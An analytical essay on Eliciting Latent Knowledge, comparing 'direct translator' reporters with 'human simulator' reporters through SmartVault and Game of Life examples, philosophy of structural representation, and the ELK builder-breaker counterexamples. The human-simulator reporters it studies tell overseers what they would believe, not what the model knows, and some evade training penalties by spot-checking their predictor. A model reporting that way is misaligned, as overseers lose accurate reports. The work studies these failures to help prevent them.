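Christiano and colleagues give the last figure as 0.5%. That is correct only if the diamond is assumed to look safe, and they don't assume this for the two 25% figures. The error doesn't affect their argument, because two independent events that each have a 25% chance would both happen about 6% of the time, far more than either 0.5% or the corrected figure. The correlation between tampering and safety is about −0.32 in the human simulator's answers and zero in the direct translator's.

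The observer's reasoning about each video is sound, given their beliefs. If the diamond looked safe only 2% of the time, as they expect, that reasoning would give a 1% chance of tampering, a 1% chance of safety and a 0.01% chance of both, so the two would be independent. The correlation is negative because the simulator combines the observer's reasoning with the predictor's video frequencies, under which the diamond looks safe more than 2% of the time. If it looked safe less often than the observer expects, the correlation would be positive. At 1%, for example, the simulator would assign each event a 0.5% chance and both a 0.005% chance, twice what independence would give.

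The correlations also depend on which videos the tester samples. If the tester looks only at videos where the diamond seems safe, at least one of the two events must have happened in each video, so the direct translator's answers are negatively correlated too, at about −0.71. The human simulator's correlation is about −0.99. The clear contrast between zero and a negative correlation appears only if the tester includes videos where the diamond disappears.

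Christiano and colleagues admit that the two events might not really be independent, since the SmartVault may have the resources for only one of them. They still claim that the human simulator will always imply the larger negative correlation if the diamond looks safe more often than the observer expects. This is too strong. Suppose that, given X, there is a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance of a successful defence, but never both. The diamond again looks safe half the time, so the simulator's correlation is still −0.32, but the direct translator's is −0.33. For this to happen, the two events have to exclude each other much more strongly than the observer thinks. A negative correlation is therefore some evidence of a human simulator, and better evidence if it turns up for many different features, but it can't settle the matter for any one of them. (Christiano and colleagues suggest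 penalising such correlations in training, and also sketch how a bad reporter could evade the penalty.)

### Cells and objects

The predictor and the observer use the same variables in both examples so far, but different ones in Christiano and colleagues' version of the Game of Life. The observations there are counts of live cells in blocks of 1,000 by 1,000. The predictor considers whole histories of the cells, discards those that conflict with the observations, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The observer does the same with histories of objects.

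Besides the diagonally moving D, the observer knows of four objects. An A has size four and stays still, a B has size three and moves back and forth, a C flickers between sizes six and eight, and an E has size thirteen and moves horizontally or vertically. Anything else counts as "active" or "stable".

A count is a very coarse description. The D is a glider, a pattern of five live cells that fits in a three-by-three square. It can face four ways, goes through four shapes as it moves, and can be in 998 × 998 positions within a block. That makes about 16 million arrangements, all with a count of five.

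Some relations survive this loss of detail. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it takes 4,000 steps to move 1,000 cells across and 1,000 down. Suppose an observer sees a glider's count of five move from one block to the block on its right, and later from there to the block below. The first crossing shows that the glider is heading right, and the second shows that it is also heading down. If nothing gets in its way, it will cross to the right again 4,000 steps after the first crossing, and down again 4,000 steps after the second. Objects that stay still in the grid also stay still in the observer's account.

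The count of live cells does not determine the next count, even though the full arrangement of cells does. Suppose three live cells are in an otherwise empty block. If they are far apart, they all die and the next count is zero. If they are in a row, the next count is three. If they form an L, the empty cell that would complete the square comes alive and the next count is four. The predictor can tell these cases apart, but an observer who knows only that the count is three can only assign probabilities to the next count.

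Those odds can be badly wrong for patterns that the observer has no concept of. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, a blog post that preceded ARC's report, gives the example of glider guns, patterns that keep emitting gliders. The post's human observer sees a gun only as what the post calls "soup", a region that changes unpredictably. The best-known gun emits a glider every 30 steps. If an observer expects an active region to emit a glider on a random 2% of steps, as in Christiano and colleagues' version, the probability of ten consecutive gaps of exactly 30 steps is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. A direct translator would still have to report these gliders, and the observer would find the report almost impossible to believe.

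One could try to define a good translation as one that preserves change. *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, an earlier post on the same problem, considers a condition of this form:

c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′))

Here s′ is a state in the AI's model, c translates it into the human's model, and t is some change, such as rotating the camera slightly. The function f′ gives the effect of t in the AI's model, and f gives its effect in the human's model. The condition requires that changing a state and then translating it gives the same result as translating it and then changing it. For example, translating a glider into a D meets the condition when t is four time steps, since both move one place along the diagonal in that time.

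The Game of Life post points out that a useless translation can also be a homomorphism with respect to the passage of time. For example, a translation could send every state to the empty grid, which stays empty forever, but it would give no information about where anything is. A test for structure would have to require that the translation preserve enough of the relations people want to ask about.

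### Contrast cases in the grid

The same post describes a contrasting case in which observers use a glider to find out whether a region is empty, and protect the glider's path with thick walls of still cells. An adversary turns part of a wall into soup that keeps its cell count constant. The soup can interfere with the glider, but the count looks like that of an intact wall. A direct translator outputs "soup" and a human simulator outputs "still". With ordinary soup, whose count fluctuates, both would output "soup".

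The earlier post on world-model mismatches suggests a way the two translations might differ here. The intended translation labels a real wall "wall" and a fake wall "fake", while the translation through observations labels both "wall". But many states that are almost the same as the fake wall, such as those where the soup regulates its count slightly less well, would look suspicious to the observer, so the translation through observations labels them "fake". Nearly identical states in the grid therefore end up far apart in the observer's model. The two reporters would then differ in how they relate states to each other, even though both describe walls and soup. To test for this difference, one would need to know which of the AI's internal states are close to each other in the relevant sense, and the post finds no reliable way to establish this.

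*Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives illustrative figures for how often observations and reality agree. Two sensors lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal, so a glider that passes the first reaches the second 100 steps later. Scientists who see only the sensors notice that the second often fires 100 steps after the first. In the illustration, gliders produce this sequence on 0.004% of steps, coincidences on 0.0001%, and an expanding pattern called an acorn on 0.000001%, though ARC isn't sure that an acorn can produce it.

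These figures imply that scientists who call every such reading a glider will be right about 97.5% of the time. If the score also includes the steps when nothing happens, they will be wrong only about once in a million steps. The higher score doesn't show that they are better at recognising gliders, because almost all the steps it counts have nothing to recognise. Neither score can be used to predict their accuracy in a world with machines built to fool the sensors. ARC notes that such machines are possible in the Game of Life, at least when the sensors are part of the grid.

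### Why translation can be the more complex method

To answer a question about a D, the direct translator needs a definition of "D" as a pattern of cells. It then adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears at the right place and time. The human simulator instead needs the observer's rules for how objects behave. Christiano and colleagues compare how much information each reporter needs.

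The translator needs little information for a glider, because nine bits, or yes-or-no choices, are enough to write down a three-by-three square of cells. An object that fills a square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells takes a million bits to write down if its pattern has no regularities. The observer's rule for that object could still consist of a size, a direction and a speed, and about 20 bits are enough for any size up to a million. The translator's dictionary grows in proportion to the number of cells in the objects, and Christiano and colleagues expect the observer's rules to grow more slowly. For large enough objects, the direct translator could therefore be more complex than the human simulator.

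A similar argument applies to computation. The translator has to check every cell of a pattern, while the simulator only has to check whether an object's history fits the counts. Christiano and colleagues assume that observers of larger objects would also count cells in larger blocks, so the simulator's work grows more slowly than the translator's.

The predictor can be simple, because the rules of the Game of Life take only a few lines, however large the grid. ARC lists among the features that make ELK hard that a predictor's net can be enormous and still have a shorter description than the human's.

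These arguments show only what can happen, not what usually happens. Large patterns often contain repeated parts, which would shorten the dictionary. The post on world-model mismatches also raises a more general doubt. A system that contains the AI's model and a translation into human terms already contains most of the information in the human's model. It would therefore need fewer extra bits to describe the human, and the translation might save at least as many bits as it adds. The post says the human simulator may well be simpler anyway, but calls the argument shaky.

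How closely the two nets match affects which reporter is simpler. In the four-state vault, the predictor and the observer have the same node for the diamond, so the translator only has to copy its value, while the simulator has to read the screen and infer the diamond's location from it. In the Game of Life with large objects, no cell corresponds to an object, so the translator needs a long dictionary to answer.

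## Does graded resemblance make directness a matter of degree?

In the worked cases, the observer's net ranged from an exact copy of the vault's net to a rough guess about what a glider gun would do next. A model of the observer's beliefs would therefore resemble the world closely in some cases and poorly in others. This suggests an argument that no sharp line separates direct reporters from human simulators:

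1. Resemblance to the world comes in degrees.
2. Both reporters' answers rest on states that resemble the world.
3. So resemblance alone can rank reporters, but it cannot sort them into two kinds.
4. An answer is direct to the extent that the states it rests on resemble the world.
5. So directness is a matter of degree.

The first three steps are about what a test can detect, and the last two are about what directness is, so a reader can accept the limit on the test without accepting the conclusion about directness. For example, height alone can't sort people into adults and children, but adulthood isn't a matter of height.

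### Three ways to score a resemblance

The definition of a homomorphism doesn't allow for degrees, because a mapping that puts one pair of items in the wrong order is simply not a homomorphism. One way to get degrees is to count the relations that survive. If h assigns an internal state to each thing in the world, R is a relation in the world and U is the corresponding relation among states, then:

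share preserved = (pairs where both R(a, b) and U(h(a), h(b)) hold) / (pairs where R(a, b) holds)

In the corridor with twelve floor tiles, let R be "nearer the entrance than". A map with a separate state for each tile preserves all 66 pairs, a share of 1. The observer's three regions preserve 48 pairs, or 0.73, and the belief model's two states preserve 32, or 0.48. If R is instead the looser relation "no further in than", all three score 1.

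Another way is to compare lists of features. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, treat structural similarity as gradable and refer to the psychologist Amos Tversky and the philosopher Michael Weisberg for accounts of similarity that come in degrees. In one of Tversky's formulas, M is the set of the model's features and T is the set of the target's:

S(M, T) = f(M ∩ T) / [f(M ∩ T) + α f(M − T) + β f(T − M)]

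The function f measures the size or importance of a set of features. The weight α sets the penalty for features that only the model has, and β sets the penalty for features that only the target has. Weisberg's version divides the features into attributes, which are roughly a system's properties, and mechanisms, which are the processes that produce them. It gives each group its own terms and weights.

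The vault with a looping camera has three variables (diamond, camera and screen) and two dependencies (the screen depends on the diamond and on the camera). We can count the variables as attributes and the dependencies as mechanisms. An observer who has never heard of looping lacks the camera variable and its effect on the screen, so their net has three of the five features. If every feature and penalty has a weight of 1, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. If the penalty for a missing mechanism has a weight of 2 instead, the score falls to 3/6, or 0.5.

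Neuroscientists often use a third method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), which doesn't require anyone to match up individual parts. For every pair of situations, a tester measures the distance between the system's two internal states and the distance between the two situations. This produces two tables of distances, and the score is the correlation between their entries:

RSA score = correlation, over all pairs i < j, of d(sᵢ, sⱼ) with D(wᵢ, wⱼ)

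Here sᵢ is the internal state in situation i, wᵢ is the situation itself, and d and D are the two measures of distance.

The four states of the looping-camera vault are enough for a small RSA. Let the distance between two states be the number of variables on which they differ. The translator's state contains only the location of the diamond. The simulator's state contains the observer's view of all three variables. With 1% looping, that view is "diamond there, camera normal, diamond on screen" in three of the four states, and "diamond gone, camera normal, screen empty" in the other. For example, the state in which all is well and the state in which the diamond is gone and the camera is looping differ in two variables, the diamond and the camera. The distance between them is 1 for the translator and 0 for the simulator. Counting each of the six pairs once gives these scores:

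| Variables in the description of the vault | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Diamond and camera | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Diamond, camera and screen | 0.34 | 0.73 |

Both reporters are the same in every row. The ranking reverses because the screen is also part of the vault, and the simulator's states follow it perfectly. The translator loses points for ignoring variables it wasn't asked about.

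In *Meaning from matching*, Mamak and Milkowski (2025) interpret RSA as detecting networks of correspondences, and add that RSA alone cannot fully characterise a representational mechanism. The simulator's states show why, since they correspond to the screen, the observer's beliefs and, partly, the diamond.

Resemblance comes in degrees only once someone has chosen the relations, features and weights. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect more similarity to bring more success only up to a point. They point out that useful maps simplify and even distort, because a map that copied everything would take too much effort to make and use.

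### Ranking and sorting

Even if both premises are true, resemblance could still sort reporters into two kinds. Mice and elephants both have weight, and weight comes in degrees, but we can still tell them apart by weighing them. The argument also needs the premise that direct translators' scores overlap with human simulators' scores.

Whether the two reporters' scores overlap depends on the observer. If the observer has no concept of glider guns, a model of their beliefs will lack relations that the predictor's model has, and the gap between the scores may be wide enough to tell the reporters apart. But if the observer's net matches the vault's net exactly, the scores tie and resemblance can't rank the reporters, even though one of them still gives the wrong answer when the camera loops. A structural test would therefore work less well the more the observer knows, although anybody would want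 to employ well-informed observers.

The premise that both reporters rely on world-like states also has exceptions. A simulator that looks up the observer's answers in a randomly ordered table has no such states. The premise is plausible for larger systems, where a table is impractical, but its meaning depends on how much of the system an answer is said to rely on.

### Comparing the wrong part of the system

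Suppose a tester examines only the reporter, since that is the part people added and trained to answer questions. A direct translator can be very simple, because the predictor has already inferred what happened. In the three-variable vault, a translator that answers questions about the diamond copies the value of one node. It has one of the vault's five features (three variables and two dependencies), so it scores 0.2 on feature matching with equal weights. A human simulator for a well-informed observer has all five, so it scores 1. The tester would conclude that the simulator is more direct than the translator.

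The same reversal happens in the Game of Life. The human simulator needs the observer's rules for how objects move, but the translator doesn't, because the predictor's cells already show where each pattern will be. The translator therefore need not contain the relation "turns into, four steps later".

Comparing whole systems would remove the reversal, but both systems contain the same predictor, so the structural test considers only the states that an answer depends on. However, a human simulator's answer also depends indirectly on the predictor's model of the vault. The simulator reads the predicted video, which the predictor generates partly from its state for the diamond. If the camera is working and that state changes from "there" to "gone", the predicted video changes, and so does the simulator's answer.

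The tester could stop at the last states before the answer that represent the diamond's location in any form. For the translator, apart from its own output, these would be in the predictor's model, and for the simulator they would be in the belief model. The test needs this comparison, but to make it the tester has to know how each reporter produced its answer, and anyone who knows that already knows which reporter is direct.

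This is a good reason to reject the premise that directness consists in resemblance. Directness depends on how an answer is produced. A direct answer depends on the predictor's picture of the fact in question without passing through what an observer would think. Similarly, a friend who repeats a witness's story about a robbery is giving hearsay, even though the friend's account may be as accurate as the witness's.

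### The dispute over detectors

Philosophers have debated a similar question about a different distinction. They ask whether resemblance, which comes in degrees, can make structural representations such as maps different in kind from detectors. A detector, also called an indicator or receptor, is a state that occurs reliably under some condition, like the sounding of a smoke alarm.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that they are, because a map's success depends on its resemblance to its target. They use an interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y if changing X, and nothing else that affects Y, would change Y in some circumstances. Here X is the degree of resemblance and Y is how well the system does its job. Their main example is the hippocampus of a rat, where certain cells fire when the rat is in particular places, and cells for nearby places tend to be active together.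 If someone scrambled these patterns of joint activity, the rat should get worse at finding food in a familiar maze, and more scrambling should make it worse still. (This is a thought experiment, which they do not report carrying out.)

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the rat's brain alone explains what the rat does, but not whether it succeeds. The same change to the rat's map could help it in one maze and hurt it in another. This is their reply to the possible objection that changing the rat's brain causes the failure, so resemblance has nothing to do with it.

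They contrast the rat with a thermostat, in which a metal strip bends as the temperature changes. The strip's shapes normally resemble the temperatures, since the shape for 33 °C is closer to the shape for 34 °C than to the shape for 17 °C. If someone altered the strip so that its shape at 33 °C was closer to its shape at 17 °C than to its shape at 34 °C, the thermostat would work as well as before, provided that each temperature still produced its own shape and each shape still set the furnace correctly. The resemblance between shapes and temperatures therefore doesn't help the thermostat work.

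They also say that a detector-based system is controlled by its surroundings. A person who knows a city well can turn left when they see the church, whereas a newcomer with satellite navigation follows a route the device worked out from its stored map.

Morgan (2013) challenged the distinction between maps and detectors, and the philosophers Nirshberg and Shapiro later argued that the difference is only one of degree. They imagine a series of spring scales that respond to weight in larger and larger steps. We can do the same with Maley's thermometer, whose column has 101 possible heights. If its steps were ten degrees instead of one, it would have 11 heights and still preserve the order of temperatures. If it had only two heights, with the change at freezing point, it would be a frost detector. The column doesn't stop preserving order at any point in this series, so on this view a detector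 is a very coarse map.

Nirshberg and Shapiro also reply to the case of the altered strip. They suggest that if the system still treats each shape correctly, the shapes do stand in relations that mirror the temperatures, though one needs the right key to see them. But then the furnace's responses supply the order that the shapes lack, and if a system's responses can do that, almost any set of states can be said to resemble almost anything.

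Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, takes the objection further by pointing to a resemblance in time. If the room goes from 17 °C to 33 °C over an hour, the strip must go from its 17 °C shape to its 33 °C shape over the same hour. Rearranging the shapes leaves this resemblance intact, and a strip that lost it would set the furnace wrongly. Facchin concludes that some receptors meet even the most demanding conditions for structural representation. Since Facchin takes receptors to be mere links in a causal chain, like the firing pin of a gun, the conditions can't be enough to make something a representation. But the resemblance in time amounts only to the strip being in the right state at the right moment, which is what it means to be a reliable detector.

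The philosopher Nicholas Shea takes a stricter view of what counts as using a resemblance. As Facchin and Artiga describe it, some later part of the system must be sensitive to the relation between the states, and the corresponding relation in the world must matter for what the system does. Vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for different predators. Even if higher-pitched calls happened to go with taller predators, monkeys that respond to each call separately would not use the match.

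Artiga thinks the two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by "using a structure". On the loosest definition, a cricket's cell that switches on when it detects a bat's ultrasound is a structural representation. A stricter definition requires the system to use the relation between its states, and the cricket doesn't use the relation between the cell's "on" and "off" states. Suppose the cell fires 50 times faster when on than when off, and an injection raises this to 100 times. The cricket would escape as often as before, as long as the cell still switched on for bats.

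But the stricter definition still admits very simple mechanisms. Bees learn to associate a colour with nectar, and the association is useful to the extent that it matches a lasting link between the two. Bees that learned to look for pink in a garden where a child had painted the flowers would do badly once the paint was gone. Adding requirements, such as use in planning when the target is absent, can exclude simple learning. Artiga suspects that these requirements then provide most of the explanation, and doubts that they mark out a natural kind, since a mechanism can meet some of them without meeting the others.

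### What carries over to reporters

None of these positions settles whether directness comes in degrees, because the belief model and the predictor's model would usually fall in the same category. Both can have parts whose relations the system uses, and both can represent events that haven't happened yet. Even if Gładziejewski and Miłkowski are right that maps differ in kind from detectors, a human simulator may contain a map.

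Coarseness and directness vary independently, so the claim that detectors are coarse maps doesn't make directness a matter of degree either. A translator is direct even if its only possible answers are "inside the SmartVault" and "outside". A simulator of an observer who tracks every floor tile is fine-grained but still indirect, and making its model finer would not make its answers any more direct.

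Two systems can have the same resemblance and use it differently. A reporter in training succeeds by matching the labels. If some labels reflect the observer's mistaken belief that alarms attract thieves, a simulator that copies the mistake will match more labels, even though the mistake makes its model less like the vault. Its success depends on resembling the observer's beliefs, and any resemblance to the vault is a by-product. A direct translator's success on the correct labels depends on whether the predictor's model resembles the vault.

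This would be a difference in kind, based on a resemblance that comes in degrees. But the difference disappears under ARC's assumption that all the labels are correct. If the observer is right about everything in training, a belief model that is more faithful to the observer's answers is also more faithful to the facts those answers are about. Success in training then depends equally on both resemblances. To find out which one the reporter uses, one would have to separate them, for instance by intervening on the network's states.

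### When everything resembles everything

The scores so far depend on someone having chosen sensible relations to compare. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed what happens without that choice, when he objected to Bertrand Russell's view that our scientific knowledge of the physical world is knowledge of its structure.

Take three rooms in order from the entrance, and any three neurons. Pair each room with a neuron in any way, and call the pairing f. Then define a relation U on the neurons as follows:

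U(f(a), f(b)) holds exactly when room a is nearer the entrance than room b

By construction, the neurons under U are isomorphic to the rooms in their order. The same construction would work with any other one-to-one pairing, or with three pebbles instead of neurons. So if any relation is allowed, the claim that three neurons have the structure of the rooms means only that there are three of them.

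If testers can choose any relation they like, every system with enough states gets a perfect score. That undermines the degree argument, because it leaves no degrees of resemblance to argue from.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam later made a related argument about language. If we can choose freely what words refer to, and the world contains enough things, we can make any consistent set of sentences true. "Diamond" could refer to eggs, as long as we reinterpret other words to fit.

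A 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, applies this reasoning to ELK. The labels are the sentences, and the predictor's states are what the words refer to. Training rewards any interpretation of those states that makes the labels true, even an unintended one. The post describes a reporter that first works out what the human teacher would say, then constructs an interpretation of the predictor's states that makes this true. Such a reporter would count as a translator, but it would give exactly the same answers as a human simulator.

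The notation for the two reporters makes this easy to see. The human simulator outputs q(B(x)), where x is the part of the predictor's picture z that the observer would see. Because x is part of z, we can define a new function T′ by:

T′(z) = B(x)

The human simulator now outputs q(T′(z)), which has the same form as the direct translator's q(T(z)). Every human simulator is a direct translator if T′ counts as a translation. So distinguishing the two reporters requires restricting what counts as a translation, and Christiano and colleagues admitted that they couldn't define the functions that make up T.

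The usual reply to Newman and Putnam is that not every relation or interpretation should count. One could allow only natural relations, such as distance or cause, though it is hard to say what makes a relation natural. Shea's conditions are a more practical restriction. The relation U we defined on three arbitrary neurons would usually fail them, because nothing else in the network responds to it. In tests on trained networks, researchers often restrict the mappings instead, for example to linear functions.

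Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, shows how difficult it is to find a restriction that is neither too tight nor too loose. Flint wanted to be able to tell from a machine's internals what it knows, so that people could discover, for instance, that a robot vacuum cleaner had built a sophisticated model of human psychology. As the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarises Flint's series of posts, it rejects four definitions of the accumulation of knowledge:

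- Growing physical resemblance to the world is too strict, because it excludes a map stored as zeros and ones.
- Growing mutual information, a measure of how much one thing's state reveals about another's, is too loose. Light reflected from people's activities affects the electrons in a rock, so the rock would know a great deal about human affairs.
- Counting only the information in a system's digital states gives a video camera that is always recording more knowledge than a person.
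- Counting only what guides action excludes a chart of a coastline on a ship that sinks before anyone can use it.

The sunken chart example is less of a problem for ELK, because a predictor uses its model of the vault whenever it predicts a video. Requiring the system to use the structure would therefore not exclude the knowledge people are trying to elicit.

These restrictions exclude pebbles and arbitrary sets of neurons, but not a good belief model. The reporter's later steps respond to the relations in that model, and those relations correspond to relations in the vault that matter to the question. T′ is the observer's ordinary reasoning about a video, so it isn't an artificial construction either. Restricting the mappings makes degrees of resemblance meaningful again, but it also brings back the overlap between the two reporters.

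### Representing something and matching it

How well a picture matches someone doesn't determine whom it represents. A photograph of one identical twin matches the other about equally well, but it is a photograph of the twin who stood in front of the camera. A bad portrait still represents its sitter, even if it looks more like a stranger.

In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, Facchin separates two questions that a theory of representation might answer. The status question is why something is a representation at all, and the content question is why it represents one target and not another. The dispute over detectors is mostly about status. The difference between the two reporters is about content, because it depends on whether a state represents the diamond or the observer's belief about it. *ELK Thought Dump*, a blog post relating ELK to ideas from philosophy, also treats the problem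 of ascribing meaning as central to ELK.

The most promising way out of the degree argument is to ask about a state's target, the thing it represents. Suppose the diamond is gone, the camera is looping, and an internal state has the value "there". If the state represents the diamond, it is wrong, but if it represents what the observer believes, it is right. The conditions under which the state would be correct differ even if the observer's net matches the vault's perfectly, so there is no need to decide how much resemblance is enough.

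Recanati's account of belief reports complicates this a little, because it treats a representation of someone's belief about the moon as also being about the moon. If that is right, a belief model is about the vault as well as the observer. But Bob's report that Tom thinks the moon is made of cheese is true if Tom thinks so, whatever the moon is made of. Likewise, only the observer's beliefs determine whether the belief model is correct.

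It is harder to say what makes a state represent one target instead of the other. Resemblance can't settle this, since the belief model resembles both. A common answer is that use determines the target. Facchin describes an account by Gładziejewski on which a map represents a particular target because it guides the system's actions towards that target. On this account, a map that someone uses to walk around Paris represents Paris, even if another city has the same layout. Nirshberg and Shapiro observe that once use determines the target, resemblance is no longer central to the theory.

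This works less well for a reporter, because it only gives answers. The answer "safe" might be an action directed at the diamond, or one directed at a labeller who will compare it with their own answer. Gładziejewski's account also requires that the system can detect errors in its representation, but training corrects a reporter by comparing its answer with a label. That label is both a statement about the diamond and a record of what the observer believed. When the labels are always right, neither the way the reporter uses its representation nor the way training corrects it favours the diamond or the observer's belief as the target.

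There might even be no fact about which target some states represent. Imagine a reporter that answers "safe" whenever a diamond is visible on the screen, and has only ever dealt with working cameras. We could describe its one relevant state as representing the diamond, the image, or the observer's belief, and nothing in its structure or past use clearly favours one description. Its directness would then be indeterminate, which is different from being partly direct. A more elaborate simulator gives a tester more evidence. If it contains steps that work out what the observer can see and would infer, those steps make sense as part of a model of the observer, but would be odd in a model of the vault.

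### Mixed reporters

Directness can still come in degrees for a reason unrelated to resemblance, which is that a reporter can combine both methods. Suppose it computes both probabilities that the diamond is safe and gives a weight of 0.7 to the predictor's and 0.3 to the observer's. If a thief has put a picture in front of the lens, the predictor's probability might be 0.02 and the observer's 0.999. The reporter would answer:

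0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.999 ≈ 0.31

It would be natural to call this answer partly direct. A different reporter might translate directly for 70% of questions and simulate the observer for the rest. Each of its answers would be either direct or indirect, so only the reporter as a whole would be mixed.

The weights in these examples don't depend on how well either model matches the vault. If the observer understood cameras better, the belief model would resemble the world more closely, but the weights could stay at 0.7 and 0.3. The weights also don't affect the answer in ordinary cases. If the predictor and the observer both give the diamond a 0.999 chance of being safe, the blended answer is 0.999 whatever the weights are.

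## How do the counterexamples in the eliciting-latent-knowledge literature use the overlap?

Christiano and colleagues test training methods in a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a method. The breaker then describes how the predictor and the human might think, and a reporter that the method could produce in that case and that would give clearly wrong answers. A single possible case defeats a method, so a counterexample shows that the method can fail, but not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues use this standard because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, before anyone has time to replace it.

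Most of the bad reporters in this literature are human simulators with something added. To defeat a method, such a reporter has to match the training labels and incur a lower penalty under that method than direct translation does. The overlap explains how it matches the labels, since a model of the observer's beliefs gives right answers wherever those beliefs are right. But the penalty usually depends on how hard it is to translate the predictor's net into human terms, rather than on the overlap.

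### Harder questions for the observer

One remedy is to train on cases that would fool an observer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to deceive the people watching the video, and then writes the labels. Christiano and colleagues imagine a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with anything. An observer who checks three at random would miss the real one 97% of the time. A reporter that simulates this observer will get many labels wrong, and a direct translator will do better.

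The breaker replies with a reporter that uses the observer's Bayes net but does better inference with it than the observer does, checking all hundred vulnerabilities. The operator planned the attack with ordinary human concepts and could explain it to the observer afterwards, so the observer's net already contains the link between vulnerability 9 and a false picture. Perfect inference in this net would take too much computation, but the reporter only has to match the predictor's inference. If the predictor correctly forecasts a normal-looking video, it must have identified the vulnerability, so the reporter can identify it too. If the predictor misses the attack, the direct translator also gives the wrong answer.

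This counterexample relies heavily on the overlap. The reporter succeeds because the human net correctly represents the camera's weaknesses, and it fails only where the net leaves something out. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an attack that exploits a fact about transistors and can corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. No human operator would plan such an attack, so no training label covers it.

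People could try to fill these gaps by having AI assistants do science for them. The bad reporter would then simulate the best-informed human that the available computation allows. As people learn more, this simulator is wrong in fewer cases, so the method improves the answers even if it never produces a translator. But the breaker needs only one remaining gap. Christiano and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with less computation than science would need. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. This part of the counterexample is about how much computation learning takes, and doesn't depend on the overlap.

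A more speculative method, imitative generalisation, searches for the change to the human net that would let people make the best predictions, and has them adopt it. The breaker's counterexample is a case of too little overlap, in which the best net might have no nodes for diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could predict the video very well, but it isn't clear how they could use it to label anything else.

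In the Alignment Research Center's early 2022 contest for new methods, which drew 197 proposals, several entrants suggested training on a series of increasingly careful judges, H(1) to H(N), hoping the reporter would extrapolate to the truth. The Center objected that training might instead produce a simulator of some later judge, H(M), who can still be fooled. If each judge's beliefs match the world better than the previous judge's, a reporter that continues the trend will become more accurate, but it will still report a judge's opinion.

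Friedl and colleagues make the same point in general terms. They call the bad outcome an "evaluation simulator", since whatever grades the answers need not be a person. In one of their examples, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and the trained system might learn to predict either whether the code works or whether the engineer would label it correct. They assume that the system and the evaluator use the same variables, so the ambiguity arises even without ontology mismatch. Penalties on how a reporter works are meant to get around their impossibility theorem by giving training a way to choose among reporters that all match the labels.

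### Penalties on size and time

A human simulator has to contain the whole human net and a procedure for inference. A direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. This suggests adding a penalty for complexity to the training loss:

total loss = loss on the labels + λ × penalty

λ sets the weight of the penalty. When all the labels are correct, only the penalty differs between the reporters, so training should favour the one with the smaller penalty.

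The breaker replies by making the predictor's net larger. The simulator stays the same size, because it depends only on the human net, but the translator may have to grow. Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that counts the people in a room. Its definition of a person gets longer as the predictor's physics moves from rigid bodies to molecules, then to atoms and fields. They admit that this growth has a limit, since the physical world is finitely complex, but they expect other kinds of mismatch to have a similar effect. Training a separate reporter for each narrow question makes the translator shorter, but the translator would still be longer than the simulator if the predictor were large enough.

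In this counterexample, the overlap's only role is to keep the simulator's answers correct in training. Training favors the simulator because translation is complex, as it was for large objects in the Game of Life. A close match between the predictor's net and the human's would help the penalty work, since the translator would need only short definitions.

A penalty on computation time is harder to defeat. The simulator has to do inference in the human net to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done. The translator's advantage may grow as the predictor does more work. But if the predictor's net has 10¹³ nodes and an answer depends on many of them, just reading them could take longer than inference in the human net.

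The time penalty would work only with training questions that are hard for the simulator but not for the translator. Encrypted text is no use, because the predictor may not be able to decipher it either. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that someone will find suitable questions, and they consider this approach much more promising than a penalty on complexity alone.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters that would work with many different predictors. A translator is specific to one predictor. It might decide whether there is a diamond in the room by testing whether nodes 38 and 187 are equal, which would give meaningless answers if those nodes represented something else. A human simulator needs to find only the video in the predictor's net, and gets everything else from its own model. The penalty therefore targets a consequence of the overlap, which is that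 the simulator has a second model of the vault and can do without most of the predictor's.

But a simulator can avoid the penalty by memorising what its predictor looks like. Before each answer, it spot-checks the predictor and outputs nonsense if it isn't the expected one. The simulator then works with only one predictor, although its answers still don't depend on what that predictor has inferred about the diamond. Memorising a predictor would normally take a lot of information, so this counterexample works only if the predictor has a short description, such as a few physical laws that apply to a huge number of particles.

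### Beliefs that settle before facts

A predictor may compute events roughly in order and produce the video last. The simulator needs the video, but the translator needs only the computation up to the point where the diamond's fate is determined. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing a reporter for the total computation behind everything it reads. In their example, a robber takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips much later. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed the theft, whereas the simulator also needs the later computation that determines whether the screen rips.

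The breaker changes the order of events. Suppose the predictor needs 100 steps to work out the whole video. At step 10, the robber makes the camera show a safe diamond from then on. At step 50, the robber either takes the diamond or gives up. The translator has to read 50 steps, and an ordinary simulator has to read all 100. But after step 10 nothing that happens to the diamond can affect the video, so the observer's belief is already clear. A reporter that notices this can answer "safe" after 10 steps.

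Christiano and colleagues describe a reporter that stops when it finds a good argument either that the diamond will be safe or that the human will believe it is. These two conclusions always agree in training, so the reporter loses no accuracy by accepting whichever argument it finds first. If this shortcut saves time on even some training cases, a penalty on computation time will favour it.

The overlap makes this shortcut harmless in training, but the counterexample also needs a difference in structure. After the tampering, the observer's belief no longer depends on the diamond, so it can be determined first. The penalty here favors the wrong reporter, even though such a difference might seem useful for telling the reporters apart.

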